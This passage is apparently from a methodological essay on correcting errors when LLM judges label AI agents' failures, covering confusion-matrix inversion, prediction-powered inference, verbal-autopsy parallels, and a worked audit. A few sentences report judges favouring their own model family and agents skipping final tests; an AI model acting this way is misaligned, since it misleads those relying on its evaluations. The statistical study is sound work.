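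A judge can fail in the same way on a new model. An evaluator might find that a judge's shares closely match human labels on one model, then reuse the judge on the next. But the match may have depended on the first model's mix of failures. In this example, the second model's chart would look just like the first's, however different that model's failures were.

Murray and colleagues score a set of shares by its total error, divided by the largest error possible:

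share accuracy = 1 − Σ |true share − observed share| / (2 × (1 − smallest true share))

The first model in the differential example scores 0.96, and the second scores 0.79. When Murray and colleagues applied their invented method to 500 random mixes of causes, its score ranged from 0.37 to 1.00. They also tried a second method that was better at recognising cause A and no worse at the other two. The first method still had the smaller error for A on 32% of the mixes, so testing on a single population can make the worse method look better.

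A score of 0.79 is also less impressive than it sounds, because random guessing scores about 0.632 on average when the list of causes is long. Flaxman, Serina and colleagues (2015), who calculated this figure in *Measuring causes of death in populations*, subtract 0.632 from the score and divide by 0.368, which puts random guessing at zero. The systematic review *Comparison of physician-certified verbal autopsy with computer-coded verbal autopsy* gives median scores of 0.68 for physicians and 0.52 for InterVA-3, a widely used program. After the correction, these become 0.13 and −0.30.

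Flaxman and colleagues also tested a program that ignores the interview and copies the cause of a randomly chosen death from its training data. After the correction for chance, it scored 0.98 out of 1 when the test deaths had the same mix of causes as the training deaths, but close to zero when the mix varied. An evaluator can likewise test whether a judge's shares can be trusted on new models by resampling the human-labelled failures into many different mixes and seeing how the error changes.

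### Inverting the confusion matrix

If the error rates are known, the equation can be solved for the true shares. For two categories,

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With both rates at 0.8, an observed 38% gives (0.38 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 30%, as it should. Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests, although King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, trace the correction to work by Levy and Kass in 1970. For many categories, the solution is

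p = (Φᵀ)⁻¹ q

Correcting each category separately with the two-category formula doesn't work in general. King and Lu point out that the specificity for A depends on the mix of failures that aren't A. In the A, B and C example, the judge mislabels 16% of the first model's non-A failures as A, but only 12% of model X's, because model X has fewer B failures and more C failures. A specificity measured on one model is therefore wrong for the other, even though the confusion matrix is the same. Separately corrected shares also generally don't add up to 100%.

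The 2026 study *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* used GPT-5.4 to classify pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper as similar or not similar. On 164 pairs with reference labels, the model's sensitivity was 0.871 and its specificity 0.968, so it would have labelled about 3% of pairs as similar even if none were. The study used these rates to correct the model's results on 65,704 pairs. This correction assumes that the error rates are constant across all the pairs, which the study lists as a limitation.

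Lee and colleagues tested the multi-category version of the correction in a simulation where a judge sorted 1,000 papers into six grades, from Strong Reject to Strong Accept. The simulated judge favored the middle grades. The true count for Accept was 200, but the judge put an average of 157 papers there. Correction with a matrix estimated from 200 labelled papers raised the average to 195. For Weak Reject, the true count was 300, and correction moved the average only slightly closer, from 322 to 280. The corrected counts also varied two to five times as much between runs as the raw counts.

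### The price of the correction

The extra variation has two sources. The error rates are themselves estimates, and dividing by J magnifies every uncertainty. For two categories, Lee and colleagues give the variance as

[ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − θ)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + θ² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here q is the observed share among n judged failures, se and sp are the sensitivity and specificity, and m₁ and m₀ are the numbers of human-labelled failures that are and are not type A. Judging more failures shrinks only the first term, so shrinking the other two requires more human labels.

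If people have to label a sample anyway, an evaluator could ignore the judge and report the shares in that sample. Lee and colleagues work out when the judge's corrected shares are more precise than the sample's. With unlimited judged failures and equal sensitivity and specificity, both rates must exceed about 85% for a category that covers half of the failures, and about 93% for one that covers 10%. None of the seven judges they tested on human preferences between chatbot answers met the condition, though GPT-4.1-mini met it on an easier benchmark.

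Rare categories are also a problem because each row of the matrix needs enough human-labelled failures of its category. One category in the Harbor-Index sample had only two. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories or assuming some structure in the errors.

Inversion can also give impossible answers. A judge with both rates at 0.8 should label at least 20% of failures A, even if none are. If the observed share is 15%, the formula returns −8%, so either the observed share is low by chance or the error rates are wrong for these failures. When two rows of the matrix are nearly alike, as B and C are in the example from Murray and colleagues, very different true shares fit the same chart, so small errors in the matrix cause large errors in the estimated shares.

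*VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) describes software that handles both problems for verbal autopsy. It leaves out labels that the algorithm assigns at almost the same rate whatever the true cause. It can also mix the estimated matrix with that of a perfect classifier, so that the corrected shares stay between 0% and 100%. Mixing makes the results more stable but weakens the correction. The software accepts any confusion matrix, so an evaluator could apply it to failure labels.

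### Combining the judge with a random human sample

*Prediction-powered inference* makes better use of the same human labels without inverting anything. The evaluator has people label a random sample of one model's failures and measures how far the judge's share is from theirs on that sample. The difference then corrects the judge's share on all the failures:

estimate = judge's share on all failures + (human share − judge's share on the sample)

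Suppose the judge puts 38% of all failures in one category. On the sample that people also labelled, it puts 40% there and people put 31%. Subtracting the 9-point difference from 38% gives a corrected estimate of 29%. The judge's shares and the human shares each add up to 100% across all categories, so the corrected shares do too.

A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight λ:

estimate = human share on the sample + λ × (judge's share on all failures − judge's share on the sample)

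With λ = 1 this is the previous formula, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the λ giving the most precise estimate goes to zero as J does. With a useless judge, the method therefore relies on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimator divides by a number close to zero. Fiedler also reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found PPI++ more efficient than the Rogan–Gladen estimator.

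The following table compares the methods when a category's true share is 30% and the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8. The judge labels 1,000 failures and people label a separate random sample of 100. The margins come from the standard variance formulas.

| Method | Centre of the estimates | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw share | 38% | ±3 points |
| Human labels alone | 30% | ±9 points |
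| Rogan–Gladen | 30% | ±14 points |
| PPI++ | 30% | ±8 points |

The raw share has the narrowest margin but is the only estimate centred on the wrong value. With this mediocre judge, the 1,000 automatic labels narrow the margin from the 100 human labels by only about a point. A better judge would narrow it further. If both rates were 0.95, the PPI++ margin would be about 5 points.

*Design-based supervised learning*, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (2023), lets the evaluator choose some failures for human labelling more often than others. Let π_i be the probability of choosing failure i, and let R_i be 1 if a person labels it and 0 otherwise. Each failure gets the value

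judge's label + (R_i / π_i) × (human label − judge's label)

where a label counts as 1 if it is A and 0 if it isn't. The average of these values estimates the share of A. If the evaluator chose a failure with probability 0.1, any error found in it counts ten times, because it stands in for about nine similar failures that nobody checked. People could therefore label half of the low-confidence failures and a tenth of the rest without biasing the shares. The condition is that every failure has a known, nonzero chance of selection, so the high-confidence ones can't be skipped altogether.

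The method was designed for regressions on collections of documents. On 18 text-classification tasks, it had low bias, and its intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. Like every method here, it depends on accurate human labels, because it estimates the shares that the human annotators would have reported, including any mistakes they make consistently.

The methods make different assumptions when an evaluator reuses old human labels. Prediction-powered inference needs a labelled sample from the population it is correcting. Suppose the old labels come from a model with a 50% share of A. The judge with both rates at 0.8 gets that share right, so the measured correction is zero. If a new model has a true share of 30%, the formula with λ = 1 and no adjustment for the changed mix of failures would leave the judge's estimate at 38%. The Rogan–Gladen estimator would recover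 the 30% because it allows the mix to change, but it assumes that the judge's error rates for each kind of failure are the same on both models.

### Using one correction for two models

In the differential example, pooling the human labels from both models to estimate one confusion matrix, then correcting both charts with it, makes the comparison worse. If each model contributes half of the labels for each category, the pooled matrix shows A failures labelled correctly 75% of the time and B failures 85% of the time.

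| | First model: A, B, C | Second model: A, B, C | Gap in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| True shares | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0 points |
| Judge's raw shares | 53%, 29%, 18% | 35%, 47%, 18% | 18 points |
| Corrected with the pooled matrix | 65%, 15%, 20% | 35%, 45%, 20% | 30 points |
| Corrected with each model's own matrix | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50%, 30%, 20% | 0 points |

The pooled correction treats the false gap as a real one that the judge's errors have shrunk, so it enlarges the gap.

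Fiedler found the same effect in real data. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic questions, and a judge marked the answers right or wrong. The true answers were available, so Fiedler could compare each estimate of the difference in accuracy with the real one. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

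| Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
| Judge's raw labels | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, one correction for both models | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate corrections | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

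In biology, the judge was much worse at marking Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 against 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw labels favored the wrong model, and the shared correction more than doubled their error, giving an interval that excluded the true difference by a wide margin. Separate Rogan–Gladen corrections avoided the false conclusion, but their interval was too wide to be informative. PPI++ favored the right model but overstated the difference.

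In mathematics, the judge's J was 0.40 for one model and 0.52 for the other, and the interval for the difference included zero. An evaluator could reasonably have used one correction for both models, but that correction produced a false lead for Qwen. This is one case study with right-or-wrong labels. Five failure categories give 20 error rates per model instead of two, so an evaluator has more rates to estimate, and more of them could differ between the models.

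### When error rates differ between countries

Verbal autopsy researchers have gone through a similar sequence. King and Lu argued in 2008 that nobody needs to assign a cause to each death to estimate the shares. If S is the pattern of reported symptoms and D the cause, then

P(S) = P(S | D) × P(D)

The survey provides P(S), the frequency of each symptom pattern in the population. Hospital records with known causes provide P(S | D), the frequency of each pattern given the cause. Solving the equation gives P(D), each cause's share in the population. The only assumption linking the hospital to the population is that each cause produces the same symptom patterns in both.

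King and Lu tested this on 2,822 deaths in Chinese hospitals, using data from three cities to estimate the share of deaths from each of 13 causes in another three. Nearly all the 95% intervals for the error included zero. An evaluator could try the same with AI failures, using features such as timeouts, tool errors and skipped tests as the symptoms. But the assumption seems harder to defend for language models, because the same kind of mistake may leave quite different traces.

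Later data showed that even medical error rates don't transfer well between countries. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) found substantial differences, which bias a correction that uses one pooled matrix. *Country-specific estimates of misclassification rates of computer-coded verbal autopsy algorithms* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) measured the differences for three programs in seven countries. The researchers compared the programs' results with an expert panel's diagnoses, based on tissue samples, laboratory tests and other records, for 1,379 newborns and 1,080 older children. One program's sensitivity to serious infections in newborns ranged from 6% in South Africa to 31% in Kenya.

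Part of the reason was that the program checks causes in a priority order, and sepsis comes near the end. Of 61 newborns whom the panel judged to have died of infection, 37 met the program's criteria for sepsis, but it gave that label to only two, because the other 35 also met the criteria for a cause higher on the list. The same rules can therefore produce different error rates in different populations, because other conditions accompany the main one more often in some places. In Beesetty's study of maths errors, a priority order likewise affected some models more than others, because their failures overlapped to different degrees.

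Estimating a separate matrix for every country takes more reference diagnoses than anyone has, so the researchers use a compromise. Their simplest model assumes that the program either recognises cause i, with probability a_i, or falls back on a habit and picks cause j with probability ρ_j:

φ_ii = a_i + (1 − a_i)ρ_i, and φ_ij = (1 − a_i)ρ_j for any other cause j

With five categories, this needs 9 numbers instead of 20. The full model starts from this pattern and departs from it where the data are strong enough, first for all the countries together and then for each one. The more reference diagnoses a country has, the more its estimated error rates depend on its own data rather than on the pooled rates.

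The correction can change the main conclusion. In a national survey of 1,192 newborn deaths in Mozambique, the three programs together put prematurity first.

| Cause | Raw share | Corrected share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious infections | 26% | 58% | 47% to 68% |
| Complications during birth | 25% | 13% | 6% to 22% |
| Prematurity | 29% | 12% | 6% to 18% |

No one knows the true causes of these deaths, so the corrected shares depend on the assumption that the programs made the same errors in the survey as on the reference deaths from Mozambique. For a country with no reference diagnoses, the researchers use the pooled error rates and widen the uncertainty according to how much the seven measured countries differ. An evaluator with human labels for several models could do the same for a new model, but two or three models would provide little basis for estimating how much a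 judge's errors usually vary between models.

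## Checks specific to comparing models

Few published failure charts come with enough human labels to estimate a judge's errors separately for each model. Without them, a reader has to work out which differences between the models are large enough to hold up despite some mislabelling. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) includes a chart of this kind for six models. Each of the benchmark's 731 public tasks requires an agent to change a real codebase so that a set of tests passes. GPT-5, itself one of the six models, read the last 20 turns of each unresolved attempt, wrote a paragraph of reasoning and picked one failure category.

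Deng and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4 overflowed its context window (the amount of text a model can take in at once) in 35.6% of its failures, and that Qwen3 32B had the highest rate of tool errors, at 42.0%. The counts in an early version of the paper match the first figure but not the second. Those counts are shown below as shares of all failures.

| Model | Failures | Never submitted | Tool use | Context overflow | Wrong solution | Syntax error | Other |
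|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 920 | 26% | 18% | 7% | 36% | 24% | 8% |
| GPT-5 | 724 | 63% | 62% | 1% | 19% | 9% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 699 | 58% | 5% | 36% | 10% | 3% | 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 915 | 46% | 39% | 7% | 18% | 31% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 789 | 28% | 28% | 0% | 33% | 26% | 1% |
| Qwen3 32B | 792 | 51% | 44% | 1% | 12% | 23% | 2% |

The table leaves out four smaller categories. GPT-5 has the highest share of tool errors by a wide margin. Four of the totals exceed the 731 tasks in the public set, so the counts must include repeated attempts or tasks from outside that set.

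Deng and colleagues give little evidence for the labels. They took the 87% agreement figure from the SWE-agent paper. They chose the 20-turn window because it matched human labels better than 10 or 40 turns did, but they don't report how well.

If the 87% did apply here, the judge would mislabel 13% of each model's failures. No category's share could then be off by more than 13 points, so label errors could create a false gap of at most 26 points between two models. They could not fully explain the 34-point gap in context overflow between Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, or the 56-point gap in tool use. They could explain the 17-point gap in wrong solutions between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, but a simpler explanation is that GPT-5 submitted a solution less often. Among failures with a submitted solution, the share of wrong solutions is 48.5% for Opus 4.1 and 51.7% for GPT-5.

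The safest findings hardly depend on the judge, since a log shows whether an agent submitted anything, and a program could check for context overflow and syntax errors. GPT-5's tool errors are less certain because the judge may have used that category as a default. The table has only three categories for attempts that were never submitted, and none covers an agent that ran out of turns. For Sonnet 4, wrong solutions could make up anywhere from 24% to 87% of submitted failures, depending on what "Other" contains.

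The scores are out of date, since newer models have replaced all six, but the revised paper shows how much a result can depend on the setup. Sonnet 4 completed 17.6% of the public tasks in the early version and 42.7% in the revision, which used a different prompt and turn limit. In the revision's failure analysis, attempts also stopped at 50 turns or $2. A dollar limit gives a more expensive model fewer steps, so prices can affect which failures appear in the chart.

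### When the judge sees more of one model

Differential error can arise because the judge has better evidence for one model. For example, Google hid Gemini's reasoning from the judge that Vira and Harris used. Xu and Gao tested the effect of deleting the reasoning from 311 runs with planted errors. Three judges found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of the runs with the reasoning and in 11% to 15% without it. The loss may be smaller elsewhere, because the errors in these runs were visible mainly in the reasoning. Without it, a simple word-based classifier found 21% of them, compared with 72% in a second agent system.

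When only one model exposes its reasoning, an evaluator can measure how much this affects a chart by removing that reasoning and labelling the same failures again. If the model's Local-Only share changes by 10 points, a 10-point gap between the two models could come from the missing evidence alone. Labelling both models' failures without reasoning makes the evidence more equal, but probably makes both sets of labels worse.

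Accuracy also tends to be lower on long transcripts. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three methods of finding the decisive step in a failed run were right almost 0% of the time in the longest of five length groups (93 to 130 steps). In *Aligning Agents via Planning* (2026), where judges compared agents' transcripts, accuracy was fairly stable below 4,000 tokens and fell sharply above 32,000. Several judges did worse than chance on the longest transcripts.

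Newer judges still have trouble with long records. Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, had people label the root causes of 50 failures with a median record of 286,000 tokens. In a single pass, GPT-5.5 had an F1 score of 0.356 and Claude Opus 4.8 had 0.471, where 1 is perfect. The judges tended to settle on a plausible cause before they had seen all the relevant evidence. Three more turns of prompting them to challenge their diagnosis and look for unread evidence raised the scores to 0.569 and 0.608. On short transcripts, where little was left to read, the extra turns often replaced right answers with wrong ones. So an evaluator can't assume that one judging procedure works equally well for a model that produces short transcripts and one that produces long ones.

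Showing the judge only the end of each transcript makes the inputs similar in length but not in completeness. The last 20 turns cover most of a 25-turn attempt but only a tenth of a 200-turn attempt, and the mistake that decides an attempt often comes early. Shortened transcripts can also mislead human reviewers. Beesetty traced two of his four disagreements about correct answers to shortened review copies that omitted the model's final answer. In the other two, the model's own output had stopped before any final answer, once in mid-sentence with nothing to mark the cutoff.

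Weaker models' failures often fit more categories, so their charts depend more on the tie-break rule. Beesetty's four weakest models had overlapping evidence in 62.6% of their failures, far more than the other eight, although the models also differed in size, training and how he ran them. Reporting each model's co-occurrence rate shows whether the same rule could affect two models' charts very differently.

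### Judges and related models

Judges often favour answers from their own model or its relatives. This bias is hard to measure because a strong model's answers may deserve high scores. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares a judge's scores for its own answers with trusted reference scores. *Play Favorites* (2025) adjusts for quality statistically and finds that Claude and GPT judges still gave higher scores to other models from their own families. The small Llama 3 8B showed the opposite bias, marking its own answers down.

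Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used a design that can be copied for failure labels. Judges from four open-weight families compared answers from all four. Let P(j, f) be the average support, from 0 to 1, that a judge from family j gives to answers from family f. The preference of family f for itself is

P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judges

This method keeps the answers fixed and changes the judge, so the quality of the answers cancels out. Qwen answers received 0.620 from the Qwen judge and an average of 0.544 from the other judges, a preference of 7.6 points. Across the four families, the preference ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points. The more obvious method compares one judge's support for its own family with its support for other families. By that method, Qwen appeared strongly biased (16 points) and Yi not at all, although the better method, which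 changes the judge, gives both a preference of 7.6 points.

Self-preference bias can persist even when the criteria are clear. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked judges whether programs would pass specific tests, then ran the tests to check. When a program failed a test, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to wrongly mark it as passing if GPT-5 had written it as if an unrelated model had. GPT-5's verdicts were 97% accurate overall, and some other judges showed no such bias. The ratio may reflect shared blind spots more than favouritism, since a misunderstanding that led GPT-5 to write a bug could also lead it to miss the bug as a judge. A model classifying failures could miss the first mistake in the same way and blame a later one.

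Hiding the models' names does little to reduce a judge's bias. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, it removed only about 8%. Using a panel of judges from different model families helps more, although Pombal and colleagues found that some bias remained.

Choosing an unrelated judge can also be hard, because a model may have learned from another company's model. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small models on 30,000 answers written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3, and used those three as judges. They trained one version of Mistral-7B on GPT-4o's answers and another on Gemini's. Each version's win rate when judged by its own teacher was on average 23.6% above its mean across the two judges. The GPT-4o and Llama pair showed no such effect. These models are from 2024, but it is still hard to tell which models are related,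 because most developers don't disclose their training data.

None of these studies measured failure categories. An evaluator can test for the same bias there by having a judge from each model's family label both models' failures. Suppose a GPT judge labels 30% of GPT's failures Near-Miss and a Claude judge labels 20% of the same failures that way. For Claude's failures, the GPT judge's figure is 22% and the Claude judge's is 24%. The GPT judge is 10 points more lenient than the Claude judge on GPT's failures and 2 points stricter on Claude's, so the choice of judge changes the gap between the models by 12 points. A judge from a third family can help show which of the two is further off, but only human labels can show which is right.

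### Each model has its own set of failures

Even with perfect labels, comparisons between models would have a selection problem, because a judge reads only the tasks that a model failed, and a stronger model's failures come from harder tasks. The invented example below shows why the denominator matters.

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Failures | 600 | 200 |
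| Failures from misreading the task | 240 | 120 |
| Share of failures | 40% | 60% |
| Rate per task attempted | 24% | 12% |

Misreading accounts for a larger share of the stronger model's failures, but the stronger model fails from misreading on half as many tasks. The rate of misreading failures across all tasks is their share of failures multiplied by the model's overall failure rate. Users can use this rate to estimate how often to expect such a failure, and developers can use the share to see what most of the remaining failures are like.

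The same difference appears in Vira and Harris's results. Without tools, Local-Only made up 68% of Sonnet 4.5's failures, and Evasion made up 68% of GPT-5.2's. If we treat every subtask as pass or fail, these shares come to about 44% of the subtasks Sonnet attempted and 29% of those GPT-5.2 attempted.

Comparing failure rates can also mislead, because an early failure can prevent a later one. For example, an agent that can't operate its tools never gets far enough to skip the final tests, so its low rate of skipped tests isn't evidence that it is careful.

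Restricting the comparison to tasks that both models failed removes the difference in difficulty. The evaluator can then compare the labels task by task. If n is the number of shared tasks, b the number where only the first model's failure gets a certain label, and c the number where only the second model's does, then

difference = (b − c) / n

SE = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

With 200 shared tasks, b = 50 and c = 30, the difference is 10 points, with a 95% margin of about 9.

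Comparing models only on tasks they both failed discards every task that only one model failed, and these may be the most useful for telling the models apart. It also leaves a higher concentration of broken tasks, since no model can pass a task with a wrong official answer. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) gives an example of how selection can affect a comparison, though it used the opposite restriction. It tested how two vision models handled negated questions, using only images that both had first answered correctly. These made up 90% of one dataset and 38% of another. In the second, the models differed by 4.5 points on the selected images. If they did not differ on the rest, the gap over the whole dataset would be 1.7 points. I would therefore publish the comparison on shared failures alongside the rates for all tasks.

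Calculating kappa can't replace comparing models on the same tasks. Erol applied the kappa formula to the labels of two models' failures on different images and got 0.017. Erol notes that this value doesn't measure reliability, because no image had two labels to compare.

### Intervals, repeated attempts and many comparisons

If failures are independent, a share p of n failures has a 95% margin of error of 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). GPT-5.2 had about 120 failures in the spatial benchmark without tools. With 120 failures, a share of 44% has a margin of 9 points, so the interval runs from 35% to 53%. If two models had 120 failures each, their shares would have to differ by about 13 points for the interval for the difference to exclude zero.

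Failures often aren't independent. A model that misreads a task once will probably misread it again, so a second attempt adds less information than a new task would. If each task contributes m failures, and ρ is the correlation between labels for the same task, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

With five failures on each of 60 tasks and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 3. The 300 failures then contain about as much information as 100 independent ones, and the margin for a 44% share grows from 6 points to 10. Related tasks cause the same problem. The 285 subtasks in the spatial benchmark belong to only 22 tasks, so even the 9-point margin may be too small.

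Resampling by task, known as a cluster bootstrap, allows for this without an estimate of ρ:

1. Draw tasks at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original set.
2. For each task drawn, include every attempt by both models.
3. Recalculate both models' shares and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this about 2,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

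If the shares include a correction based on human labels, step 3 must recalculate the correction too. Awuni and colleagues resampled whole prompts in this way. Pombal and colleagues instead resampled individual verdicts, although their 5,685 programming tests came from only 177 problems. A faulty program often fails several tests at once, so the interval they report for GPT-5's ratio, from 16.6 to 24.6, is probably too narrow. Beesetty's problems came from eight templates, which are too few groups for resampling to give a dependable interval.

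Six models make 15 pairs, so comparing every pair on each of the nine categories of *SWE-Bench Pro* takes 135 tests. If the models did not differ, about seven of these tests would still be significant at the 5% level by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of about 0.0004. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than 0.05 × (its rank / the number of tests), and counts that result and all those before it as significant. This keeps the expected proportion of false findings among the significant results to about 5%. Choosing one or two comparisons before seeing the labels avoids most of these chance findings.

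In Erol's failure labels, GPT-4o put 20.4% of the larger model's failures on one dataset in a category called Prior Bias, against 4.2% of the smaller model's. These percentages exclude failures in two other categories from the denominator. Out of all 100 failures per model, the counts are 11 and 3. An exact test gives a p-value of roughly 0.05, and this is one of six comparisons across two datasets, so the difference could easily be due to chance even if every label is correct.

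### An audit of two models with 300 failures each

Suppose models X and Y each attempt the same 600 tasks once and each fail 300. A judge using the five labels from the spatial benchmark assigns Local-Only to 50% of X's failures and 35% of Y's. If we treat the failures as independent and the labels as correct, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of 8 points, so it looks like a clear result.

Before anyone labels failures by hand, the evaluator writes down the comparison of interest, here the Local-Only share, and the results that would lead them to abandon it. People then label a random sample from each of the judge's categories, separately for each model, without seeing the judge's label or the model's name. A reasonable start is 40 failures from the category of interest and 20 from each of the others, or all of them if a category has fewer than 20. Here that makes 115 per model.

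| Judge's label | X: failures | X: checked | X: Local-Only according to people | Y: failures | Y: checked | Y: Local-Only according to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local-Only | 150 | 40 | 34 | 105 | 40 | 32 |
| Near-Miss | 60 | 20 | 4 | 90 | 20 | 7 |
| Evasion | 45 | 20 | 2 | 60 | 20 | 4 |
| Overthinking | 30 | 20 | 2 | 30 | 20 | 3 |
| Misframed | 15 | 15 | 0 | 15 | 15 | 0 |

To estimate the true number of Local-Only failures, the evaluator multiplies the size of each row by the fraction that people called Local-Only, then adds up the rows. For X this is

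150 × 34/40 + 60 × 4/20 + 45 × 2/20 + 30 × 2/20 = 147

or 49% of 300. The same sum for Y gives 132, or 44%. The gap has shrunk from 15 points to 5, with a margin of about 12, so the data no longer show which model has more Local-Only failures.

The table also shows that the gap shrank because the judge recognised about 87% of X's Local-Only failures (127.5 of 147) but only 64% of Y's (84 of 132). Its Local-Only labels were correct at similar rates for both models (85% for X and 80% for Y), so checking only those labels would have missed the problem. An evaluator who found this pattern would next want to check whether Y's transcripts were longer or lacked reasoning that X's included.

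A second person should label about 60 of the sampled failures from each model, to test whether people can apply the categories. Many evaluators would require a kappa of about 0.6, but any cut-off is a convention. With 60 failures, a kappa of 0.60 has an interval from about 0.40 to 0.80. If kappa is low, I would read the disagreements and rewrite the definition before going further.

Three results should stop the evaluator from stating that the models differ in this category:

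- The two people can't agree on it for one of the models, even after a revision and a fresh sample.
- One model's transcripts lack the evidence that people need to decide.
- The interval for the corrected gap includes zero, as it does here.

Barke and colleagues report 20 to 24 minutes per run, so the 350 labels would take one person 117 to 140 hours, or about three weeks of work. Even if people labelled all 600 failures, the margin would be about 8 points, which is still too wide for this comparison. A margin of 5 points would take roughly 760 hand-labelled failures per model.

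The evaluator should publish the numbers of tasks and failures, both models' corrected shares with their intervals, the rates per task attempted, and the comparison on shared failures. Other researchers will also need the judge's exact version and prompt, the limits on turns and cost, every label that fitted each failure, and the human labels for each model. In this example, the chart would show Local-Only at 49% ± 8 points for X and 44% ± 9 points for Y, and would not rank the two models by their Local-Only shares.
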